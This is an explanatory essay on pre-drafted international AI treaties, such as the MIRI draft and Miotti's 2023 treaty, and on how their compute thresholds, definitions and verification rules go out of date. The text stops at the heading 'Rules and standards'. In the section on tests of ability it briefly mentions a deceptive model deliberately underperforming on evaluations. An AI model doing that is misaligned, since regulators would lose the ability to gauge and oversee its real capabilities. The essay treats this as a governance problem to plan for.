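# Pre-drafted AI agreements and the problem of obsolescence

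## What a pre-drafted AI agreement is and why it can go out of date

A pre-drafted AI agreement is an international treaty text, or part of one, written before governments are ready to negotiate it. The writers hope that states will take it up later, when events have made them willing to sign. It is also called an "off-the-shelf" agreement. Several research groups have published such texts since 2023, mostly to limit or supervise the building of the most powerful AI systems.

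Treaties tend to take years to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I, their 1991 treaty on nuclear arsenals, on and off for nine years. That is more than twice as long as the public has had chatbots like ChatGPT, which came out in 2022. A government that starts drafting in the middle of an AI emergency will probably finish too late. A text written years earlier would be ready, but it would describe the AI of the year it was written. It may no longer fit when governments need it, and how well it fits will differ from clause to clause.

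### The case for writing early

The main statement of the case comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) begins by arguing that better summits and clearer principles will achieve little, because the leading states do not want what a binding agreement would demand of them. On its account, the United States has no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate that industry at home, and at present it would rather not regulate it at all. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Middle powers such as the UK are counting on AI for growth and no longer want strict rules.

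A crisis could change that. The paper's examples include financial markets that freeze after a chain of AI failures, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, and a system that turns out to be beyond human control. Events like these shorten the time for decisions and weaken the players who would normally block them. They also leave little time for drafting, so leaders "should not negotiate from scratch", and Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have texts ready beforehand, in modules that suit different emergencies. They also see an advantage in drafting under calm conditions, when drafters can agree on wording and leave enforcement, the sharing of burdens and the limits on sovereignty until states come to approve the text. But those are the questions on which states find it hardest to agree, and the approval would fall in the middle of the crisis.

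The evidence is mixed, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge part of this, granting that crises often produce governance but don't reliably produce good governance. COVID-19 was large and urgent enough to prompt action, yet it led to few lasting international arrangements because states quarrelled over its origins, expertise became politicized and the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement. Their better cases, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, mostly show the value of institutions and expert networks that already existed. They give only one developed example for the narrower claim that having a finished text ready speeds things up. It is a US-led draft on refrigerant gases that was ready years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and it amended a treaty that already had members and regular meetings.

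Other drafters share this premise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task), published a draft agreement in November 2025. In a May 2026 *Summary* of the draft, MIRI's staff respond to the objection that there is no political will by writing that it can appear suddenly, for instance after "an alarming crisis or near miss". Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) also suspect, in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm.

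Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote an AI treaty text in 2023, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). In the same month, September, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings of technology executives demand urgent legal work between states. How old a draft will be when it is used depends on when governments act. If they act within months, a text from 2025 may need only light editing, but if they act only after a disaster, nobody can say how old it will be.

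### The technical terms

A current AI model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the automated process that uses large amounts of data to adjust the parameters until the model does its job well. It usually begins with one very large run, called pre-training. All later rounds are called post-training, and they might teach the model to follow instructions or to work through problems in steps. Inference is running the model after training, such as when a chatbot answers a question, and it doesn't change the parameters.

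The arithmetic used in training can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. AI chips perform enormous numbers of these operations at once. Drafters often use the H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA, as a unit for measuring other chips. It performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it stores each number in 16 binary digits. At that speed, one H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), 16 would take two years, and a thousand would take about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips do not always work at full speed.

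A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. More training computation has tended to produce more capable models, so the amount used is a rough early sign of risk. The chips used for training are also physical objects, and few companies are involved in producing them. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether the threshold should count only pre-training or also post-training and inference.

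In a treaty, verification is how parties check that the others comply. For AI, this could include sales and customs records for chips, satellite and infrared images that reveal data centres, figures on electricity use, and visits by inspectors. Some researchers also propose components inside the chip that would show where it is or what it is doing. These components still need development, and chips already in use might need refitting or replacement.

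### Three published drafts

The oldest of the three, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is now a historical document. It sets out a complete "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil. This is a multilateral treaty on the United Nations pattern, open to any state, with fourteen articles, six equally authentic languages and the UN Secretary-General as keeper of the ratification papers. The parties would ban AI systems above one compute threshold, regulate those between that threshold and a lower one, and prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence outright. The treaty would require them to negotiate an enforcement agency in good faith, rather than create one at the start.

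Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in March 2025. They reviewed proposals from the previous two years and listed the provisions they would recommend, but did not write them out as legal articles. Above a compute threshold, developers would submit to audits of their models, security and management. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would judge the results. The treaty is called conditional because states would have to ensure that development paused if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. It would need both the United States and China as parties to be effective.

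MIRI's draft is the most demanding and the most detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each and notes on the older treaties they borrow from. The parties would stop large training runs, monitor medium-sized ones, move all sizeable groups of AI chips into supervised facilities and restrict some kinds of AI research. The United States and China would make the agreement first, and other countries would join afterwards. The draft leaves much of the detail to unwritten annexes, and its authors call their numbers guesses. In late 2025 they believed the plan would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), but they added that advances in AI capabilities or methods could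 weaken it.

### What can stop fitting

A draft's numbers, definitions, verification methods and choice of parties can all go out of date before it is used.

The numbers in a draft are the easiest part to see going out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate at which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, as developers find more efficient methods. After three years at that rate, a training run just under a fixed threshold would produce a model as capable as one that needed 27 times the computation when the drafters chose the figure. The unit can also become outdated. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI готова отказаться от сверхразума, если человечество не сможет его контролировать*, a Russian-language news report, OpenAI called at the end of November 2026 for limits on how far AI may outstrip people. The company regards perplexity, which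 shows how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for measuring progress. If governments adopted that measure, a cap in FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be in the wrong unit.

A treaty's definitions can go out of date even if its numerical limits are still right. Miotti's 2023 treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, which take up 32 binary digits. Developers can train faster using 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the 2023 clause counts a run done wholly in 16-bit arithmetic as zero FLOP. A sensible court or committee would convert the figures, but the wording accidentally gives an argument to any party that wants to escape the cap. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

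Verification rules depend on assumptions about where danger comes from. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring begins by checking whether chips are training new models or only running existing ones, which the draft broadly permits. That works as long as new abilities come from training. But in 2025, Scher and colleagues already saw early signs of a shift in OpenAI's o-series models, which get better answers by using more computation at inference. They also concede that if a developer has already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm when run, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means than the draft contains.

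This concession is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders would adopt the agreement during a crisis. If the crisis is a loss of control over an AI system, the dangerous model probably exists already, and leaders would be turning to a draft meant mainly to prevent its training. The MIRI draft would suit a near miss or a scare over a less capable system much better, but nobody can choose which kind of crisis occurs.

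The MIRI draft gives the United States and China the only two initial seats on the Executive Council, which governs the agreement and decides by consensus, though the Council can admit other members. This design reflects where power over AI lay in 2025, and perhaps still lies, but other countries may be the ones willing to sign. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members to make access to their markets depend on safety tests and audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. A coalition of such countries could not simply sign the MIRI draft, because without the United States and China the Executive Council would have no initial members.

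### The waiting period and the life of the treaty

Each set of drafters foresaw change and included some way of updating the agreement, such as review conferences or amendment rules. But a pre-drafted agreement first goes through a waiting period between its writing and its adoption by states. The update provisions work only after entry into force, when the text becomes binding, because until then there are no parties to hold a conference or vote on an amendment. During the wait, only the drafters or other volunteers can keep the text current, and nothing obliges them to.

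Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty would have its parties meet in Geneva one year after entry into force to review the threshold, and at least once a year after that, which is frequent by the standards of arms control. Two ratifications are enough to bring it into force. If two states had ratified it in the autumn of 2026, the first review would have come around the end of 2027, about four years after Miotti and Wasil chose the threshold. The parties would have enforced the 2023 threshold for the year before that review.

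The MIRI draft can be updated faster. The head of its technical body can change a threshold immediately where delay would endanger security, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The first review conference comes three years after entry into force. If governments adopted the text in November 2028, three years after it was drafted, they would start with figures from 2025, and the conference would meet in late 2031. The emergency power could help much sooner, but only once Washington and Beijing agree on who will hold it and the new body finds staff who can work out the right threshold.

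The Conditional AI Safety Treaty avoids part of this trouble because it contains no figure. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the AI safety institutes, several of which already exist and could in principle keep a number up to date throughout the waiting period. The drawback is that the treaty's central rule is incomplete without a figure. Unless the institutes have agreed on one beforehand, someone must choose it during the crisis, and the United States and China must both accept it. As of early 2025, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together did comparable work.

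States could update a stale draft while they negotiate it, as Scher and colleagues expect them to do with the thresholds. Much of the text hardly ages anyway. Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and took much of the dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and neither part seems outdated. But every clause that negotiators reopen uses up some of the time that early drafting was supposed to save, and changing one clause can require changing others. For example, the MIRI draft allows groups of up to sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, to operate outside supervised facilities because so few chips would take impracticably long to complete a forbidden run. At full speed they would need the two years calculated above to reach 10^24 FLOP. If negotiators lowered that threshold 27-fold to make up for a three-year wait, the same sixteen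 chips would reach it in 27 days, so negotiators would have to lower the limit on unsupervised chips too.

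## Setting numerical thresholds when their meaning changes every year

Negotiators can correct the numbers in an old draft if they know why the drafters chose each one and how much more a developer can now do with the same amount of computation. The drafters are fairly open about their reasons, but that increase is much harder to estimate.

### The figures and the reasons for them

The MIRI draft sets four linked thresholds. Its parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing, while runs below 10^22 would need no permission. Groups of chips outside supervised facilities would be limited to 16 H100s.

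Nobody knows how much training computation makes an AI model dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their limit low, at 10^24 FLOP, because they thought a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. Their figure is slightly below the computation used to train good models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10^24 FLOP. They expected models trained below the limit with the methods of the day to be safe, and they wanted a buffer against better methods. Measured against DeepSeek-V3, the buffer is threefold. At the rate of progress they cite, it lasted about a year, until November 2026. The true margin is probably wider, since DeepSeek-V3 caused no catastrophe, but nobody knows by how much.

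The lower limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had published the weights (parameters) of many of them. Nobody can take back published weights, so a treaty can't stop people from running those models, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

This limit has a weakness that changing the number won't fix. Under the draft, post-training includes any further training of a model that exists when the agreement enters into force. An agreement signed in 2028 would therefore apply the 10^23 FLOP allowance to 2028 models, which will be a much better starting point than 2025 models for anyone who wants to build something dangerous.

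The reasons for 10^22 and for 16 chips are more practical. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which should deter someone from cheating with an undeclared cluster. Scher and colleagues calculated that the same chips, running at half of full speed on 8-bit numbers, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so a hobbyist wouldn't cross the lower threshold by accident. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower chip limit would be safer, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. They mention 8 chips as a possible later limit.

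The treaty that Miotti published in 2023 bans training at 10^24 FLOP and sets a lower threshold at 10^21. Between the two, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, which might include information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The text describes both figures as imperfect proxies for capability that are expected to fall as methods improve. The 2025 MIRI draft also bans training at 10^24 FLOP. If computation became three times as productive each year, that limit allowed nine times as much effective computation in 2025 as in 2023.

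Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the AI safety institutes, but they list the numbers in other proposals. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25. A treaty proposal by Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train above 10^23, and nobody above 2.5×10^25. Some thresholds trigger oversight and others a ban, which explains part of the spread, but the highest number on the list is still more than ten thousand times the lowest. At threefold progress a year, that gap equals more than eight years of progress, so a drafter's first guess may introduce more error than a few years of waiting.

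### The ageing rule

Suppose algorithmic progress divides the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability by g each year. If a model takes C operations to train on the day of drafting, an equally able model takes C/g^t operations t years later. A developer who uses T operations after t years therefore gets the ability that required T × g^t on the day of drafting. To hold the permitted ability constant, negotiators must lower a limit of T to T/g^t.

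Scher and colleagues use g = 3, an estimate from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues. Using rates above 3 shows how much the result depends on g. A rate of 6 doubles the drafters' figure, and rates around 16 or 60 are possible in an exceptional year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would. If all of that gain arrived in one year on top of the usual threefold gain, g would be between 15 and 60 that year. Such years would probably not come one after another, so the three-year figures for 16 and 60 in this table are extremes.

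| | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a 10^24 run matches a 4×10^24 run of the drafting date | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| Time until a 10^22 run matches a 10^24 run of the drafting date | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Where a ban at 10^24 should stand after three years | 3.7×10^22 | 4.6×10^21 | 2.4×10^20 | 4.6×10^18 |
| What 16 unsupervised H100s should become after three years | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.004 | 0.00007 |

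The first row uses 4×10^24 because training DeepSeek-R1, another strong 2025 model, took roughly that much compute. At threefold progress, a developer who obeyed the MIRI draft's ban could match R1 by early 2027. At sixfold progress, they could have done so by late summer 2026.

The second row shows when the draft would stop working altogether. Developers may train below 10^22 without telling anyone. By early 2030 at g = 3, or mid-2028 at g = 6, these unreported runs would match the runs that the draft now bans.

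The chip limit has to fall along with the ban, and it becomes impractical first. The fallback of 8 chips that Scher and colleagues mention would offset less than eight months of progress at g = 3. The limit would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years, around the middle of 2028, and to about 0.6 of one after three years. Inspectors already struggle to find a hundred chips and will not be able to find a single one. Scher and colleagues say that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Negotiators can always write a smaller number into a draft, but if the draft goes unused for long enough, no limit on computation will be useful.

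As of autumn 2026, the 2023 treaty is about three years old. At g = 3, its cap of 10^24 FLOP now allows models as capable as those that took 2.7×10^25 FLOP when Miotti published it. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, associated a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with models like GPT-4, then among the best. If governments adopted the 2023 text today without changing the figure, they would ban much less than it was meant to ban.

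### Where the rule is weak

The formula treats "ability" as a single quantity, which it isn't. Heim and Koessler discuss a measure called effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computation for better methods and so serves the same purpose as T × g^t. They advise regulators against using it for now. Researchers have not agreed which performance to measure, or at what point in a model's life to measure it. Technical scores, such as the error in predicting text, change smoothly as training grows but are poor indicators of what a model can do in the world. Tests of particular skills are better indicators, but their scores can jump suddenly. Two careful people can therefore get different values of g from the same models.

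A yearly average also hides sudden gains. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. They find such breakthroughs more alarming than the steady trend because a breakthrough, unlike the trend, may destabilize an agreement without warning. A threshold updated once a year could therefore be out of date soon after an update.

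Frontier progress also differs from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is how much further the leading developers get with a given amount of computation when they attempt something nobody has done. Catch-up progress is how much less computation everyone else needs to reach an ability that already exists. Catch-up progress is probably faster, though how much faster is uncertain, because followers know the ability is possible, can read about some of the methods and can train on text written by a stronger model.

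When a ban applies well below the frontier, g should reflect catch-up progress, because the danger is that a permitted run will reproduce what a much larger run did earlier. A value of g based on the leaders' progress would be too low. Freezing the frontier wouldn't remove this problem, since followers could still learn from the strongest models built before the freeze.

There are also reasons to lower a threshold more slowly, or even to raise it. Certain post-training techniques work better on larger models, according to Heim and Koessler, so developers under a low cap may gain less than average from them. They also argue that the rate of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how quickly a threshold needs to fall, since the same ability may become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself. Regulators may find that models they feared are harmless. Cheaper training may also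 bring thousands of start-ups and universities over a threshold meant for a handful of companies.

The weight those reasons deserve depends on what the threshold is for. If crossing it means filing a report and submitting to an audit, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a threshold that catches too many harmless models wastes money and inspectors' time, and raising it can be sensible. If the threshold exists to prevent superintelligence, as in the MIRI draft, better defences against today's misuse are a poor reason to allow larger training runs, so the drafters of a ban should stay close to T/g^t and accept some unfairness.

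### Research limits begin too late

The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods and allow monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. These rules are meant to hold down g by limiting algorithmic progress. If they worked perfectly, g would be about 1 from the day of adoption and the threshold would stop becoming outdated.

A ban on research has no force until the agreement is signed, so research continues at full speed during the waiting period, and the ban can't undo what researchers have discovered by then. If the wait is three years and g = 3, the parties would need to cut the threshold by a factor of 27 at the start. If the research limits then held, they would seldom need to cut it again. The threshold therefore has to be right at adoption. A small error on that day stays constant until somebody corrects it, but a threshold 27 times too high would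 immediately permit most of what its writers wanted to stop.

Progress could also be fastest during the wait. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI may soon speed up research on pre-training. He compares it to mathematics, where OpenAI's models went rather suddenly from modest results to solving open problems, and thinks a similar rush of pre-training discoveries is conceivable as soon as 2027. He has commercial reasons to find his company's models impressive, and he admits that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. But AI had already made what he calls meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models. A drafter who uses a constant g of 3 until the end of the decade is assuming that no such speed-up will happen.

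### Training computation and ability are drifting apart

The ageing rule deals with training becoming more efficient. A separate problem is that developers now get much of a model's ability outside the large training run that thresholds were designed to catch.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only the computation used in pre-training. Post-training usually took around 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. Its total is also hard to track because other companies repeat it many times on the same model. But they also reported that post-training can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times as much pre-training, so a step that adds 1% to the count may improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training. To account for this, they said regulators should set the threshold with the finished product in mind,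 perhaps with a tenfold safety margin for techniques not yet invented. They expected the gains to have a limit and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

Evidence that OpenAI published in late 2026 casts doubt on that expectation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that OpenAI's measure shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, though the two models clearly differ in ability. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

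The measure tracks the quality of pre-training, not how much computation OpenAI used, so it doesn't prove that a FLOP threshold would have missed three years of progress. It does show that models can become much more capable while pre-training barely improves. Pre-training has since started improving again. Mowshowitz sees a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a draft that dropped pre-training limits in 2025 because they looked outdated would already have had to restore them.

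Reasoning also shifts computation from training to inference, which doesn't count towards a training threshold. The MIRI draft captures some of the computation such a threshold would miss, because it limits post-training separately and counts reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as training. It has no comparable limit on inference, and Scher and colleagues say that an innovation that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a major risk to the agreement.

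All of this makes it harder to correct the threshold on adoption day. Negotiators would want to know what it took to train the most worrying systems of the time. In 2025 Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some notable models, because developers publish so little. Their reference points, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, are all open-weight models. Training figures for the closed models that led the field in 2026 are harder to estimate. Unless the developers share them, negotiators will have to base the limit on weaker systems and guess at the stronger ones.

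### Ways of writing the limit

Heim and Koessler made a first attempt at ranking eleven possible measures by how well they track risk, how easily regulators can measure them and how often they need updating. Training computation scored only "medium" on risk but "high" on ease of measurement, outside checking and resistance to cheating. No measure scored well on every criterion. The table applies similar criteria to a treaty drafter's options and adds what happens to each option before the draft is used.

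| Way of writing the limit | How well it follows danger | How easily others can check it | What makes it go out of date | What happens during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed FLOP figure with a duty to review | Fairly well when new | Easily, from chips and records | Better methods between reviews | It loosens, and nobody has to act |
| FLOP figure that falls on a schedule | Fairly well if the assumed rate is right | Easily | A wrong guess about g | It keeps adjusting |
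| Figure tied to the largest existing model | Well enough for oversight, badly for a ban | Only with developers' help | Growth of the largest runs | It rises |
| Tests of ability | Better than computation, if the tests are good | With difficulty, and after training has begun | Models outgrow the tests | Someone must write new tests |
| Company size | Badly | Easily, from accounts | Cheaper training | It hardly changes |
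| Perplexity with other evaluations | Well for pre-training, badly for reasoning | Only with a shared test text | Gains outside pre-training | Someone must look after the test text |

#### A fixed figure that somebody must review

The usual choice is to start from a fixed number and give somebody the power to change it after adoption, as the 2023 treaty and the MIRI draft both do. Heim and Koessler want regulators to review a threshold at least every couple of months. At g = 3, a limit loosens by about 20% in two months and threefold in a year, so their advice is sensible for a limit that matters. But such frequent review needs a permanent staff, which a draft awaiting adoption doesn't have.

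Governments have already tried this approach in domestic law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and told the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the threshold probably covered no existing model, since it was aimed at the next generation. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the threshold had much time to become outdated. The duty to update it did not protect it from a new president who didn't want it. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with the same initial threshold and its own updating procedure.

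The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure it against theft. The provider can try to show that its model does not pose this risk. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when technology changes.

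Heim and Koessler find the EU AI Act's instruction for updating its compute threshold confused. The instruction mentions algorithmic improvements, which make a given number of FLOP more dangerous and so are a reason to lower the threshold. It also mentions more efficient hardware, which lets more companies afford the same training run but doesn't make the resulting model more dangerous. Because the Act's underlying category is models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, they read it as implying that the threshold should move with the frontier, and so probably upwards. A Commission official who followed the instruction faithfully could justify either raising or lowering the threshold. A treaty's revision clause should therefore state whether revisions must hold constant a level of ability, a number of regulated companies or a distance from the frontier.

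US export rules on fast computers are an older example. From the 1990s onwards, the government repeatedly raised the permitted speed because ordinary commercial machines kept catching up with it. Raising a limit is politically easy, since manufacturers ask for it and nobody has to stop doing anything. An AI ban needs its thresholds lowered, and each cut would make some lawful training runs unlawful. A review conference that can act only by agreement will therefore probably lower a threshold more slowly than the ageing rule requires.

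#### A figure that falls on a schedule

Drafters could write a schedule for lowering the limit into the agreement. For example, the limit might be 10^24 FLOP on the day of publication and fall by a factor of three each year after that. The reductions would start whether or not any state had signed, which makes this the only way to keep a FLOP limit strict through the waiting period without an institution to update it.

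The guess about g, the yearly rate of progress, would sometimes be wrong, but a limit that follows it would usually be less wrong than a fixed one. If the schedule assumes threefold progress a year and the true rate is sixfold, then after three years the scheduled limit is 8 times too loose, while a fixed limit is 216 times too loose. If progress instead slows to twofold a year, the scheduled limit is about 3.4 times too strict and the fixed limit is 8 times too loose. In a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe, a limit that is too strict is better than one that is too loose.

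The schedule should also end. If the parties adopt research limits that do hold g down, automatic cuts would keep tightening limits on permitted uses to offset progress that had stopped. The new technical body could take over setting the threshold on the day the agreement enters into force. Heim and Koessler, who discuss moving thresholds in general, also want regulators to keep the power to override them. Like every FLOP limit, the schedule has a practical floor. After three years at g = 3, it would require an unsupervised chip allowance smaller than one H100.

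#### A figure tied to the frontier

Heim and Koessler give examples of self-moving thresholds that are tied to the model with the most training computation or set at a tenth of that amount. Such a threshold suits a rule meant to keep regulators' attention on the newest systems, and setting it does not require guessing g.

A cap set as a fraction of the largest training run is close to useless for a ban. Heim and Koessler put the growth in computation for large training runs at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a cap set at a tenth of the largest run would rise 64-fold during a three-year wait. If the amount each operation achieves also tripled every year (g = 3), it would grow 27-fold over the same period. The cap would then permit about 1,700 times as much as when it was written, measured by the methods of the drafting date. The developers the treaty was meant to restrain would raise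 the limit by competing to train larger models. Setting the cap would also require knowing how much computation the largest run used, the figure closed developers are least likely to publish.

#### Tests of ability

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but they chose FLOP because no one can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training. A drafter would need to know in advance which runs to stop, but a model can be tested only once it is at least partly trained.

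Tests are also hard to make trustworthy. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can produce very different scores, and that it is particularly difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. A company could choose convenient tests or train its model to do badly on them, and a deceptive model might underperform on its own. But better training methods don't loosen a limit based on such tests, because a treaty that forbids systems with a certain dangerous ability applies however little computation the developer needed.

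But tests also become outdated. PauseAI proposed a threshold that includes models expected to exceed GPT-4, which was a demanding standard when GPT-4 was new but is now a very low one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki observes that the benchmarks of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, meaning that models had nearly reached full marks and the scores no longer separated good models from better ones. A list of tests in a 2025 treaty would probably be worthless by 2030, though a list of forbidden abilities might still be useful. Heim and Koessler propose using computation as the first filter and tests as the second, so that regulators run expensive evaluations only on the few models that may need them.

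#### Company size

A treaty could instead apply to companies whose revenue or research spending exceeds a set amount. Accountants already check those figures, and they don't change when somebody invents a better training method. But they are a poor measure of danger. The rule would miss a small company with good methods and borrowed weights, and might miss a government laboratory, which has no revenue. As training becomes cheaper, more of the risk moves to organisations the rule doesn't cover.

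Thresholds based on the number of users have similar problems. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users rely on it. That is a reasonable measure if the concern is a widespread failure, but Heim and Koessler add that it is a poor guide to the risk from a model that escapes control or is stolen before release. A developer's size is useful mainly for deciding whether it can afford the paperwork.

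#### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would measure the models themselves, using perplexity "alongside other evaluations". News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the limits could change as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Under OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the question at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The post contains no number and does not say who would enforce the thresholds.

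To measure perplexity, a developer runs a model on a passage. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer takes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token and averages these values over the whole passage. That average is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 1 would score 0.

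Pachocki's essay gives OpenAI's scores on its main test text, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing the mathematical results that impressed him, and he expects further surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, the mathematical model gave it 47%, and a model at 0.69 would give it 50%. The next step he expects, from 0.76 to about 0.69, looks tiny but is nearly as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

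A perplexity limit appeals to treaty drafters because better pre-training methods don't loosen it. If someone discovers how to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the computation, a FLOP limit becomes ten times too high, while a perplexity limit of 0.70 applies as before. Heim and Koessler's 2024 ranking put loss above training computation for how closely it tracks risk, and only slightly below it for ease of measurement. A developer can measure perplexity during a run and stop at the limit. But the developer can't know the score before the run starts, so an inspector could not use perplexity alone to decide which runs to permit.

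Pachocki acknowledges drawbacks to using perplexity. Laboratories use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its score. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is truly unpredictable. Near that minimum, small improvements would mean larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would permit bigger and bigger jumps.

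Because perplexity doesn't register gains from reasoning, a limit based on it would have restricted little in recent years. If governments had set one just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023, the evidence Mowshowitz discusses suggests that OpenAI could have built nearly everything up to GPT-5.2 while crossing it only slightly, if at all. A perplexity limit therefore avoids the kind of ageing that hurts a FLOP limit most, but not the kind that dominated from 2023 to 2025. It would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations OpenAI mentions, which brings back the difficulties of testing ability.

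Scores would also be hard to check. Pachocki reported scores on OpenAI's internal codebase, which outsiders don't have, so they can't repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz adds that scores depend on how a laboratory divides text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to predict. OpenAI changed its way of doing this between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that the test text was small. An international limit would need a single test text, kept secret from every developer because a model trained on it would score far too well. The text would need replacing from time to time, and the scoring method couldn't depend on tokens.

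None of that exists yet, so a pre-drafted agreement can't simply replace its FLOP figure with a perplexity figure. Perplexity could be more useful for measuring g. If a model trained on 10^23 FLOP this year predicts a fixed text as well as last year's model did on 3×10^23, then pre-training has become three times as efficient, and a drafter can adjust the FLOP limit by an observed rate instead of a guess from 2024. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for their monitored band, where the technical body would evaluate medium-sized models partly to see how quickly methods were improving, but that body would not exist until the agreement did. Researchers could start making the comparison now with openly released models, since anyone can test their weights and some have published estimates of the computation used to train them.

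## Defining what the agreement covers

A limit on training computation applies only to what the agreement counts as training. If a method of improving models falls outside that definition, developers can use it no matter how low the limit is. Drafters therefore have to define activities that may change before anyone signs.

### Rules and standards

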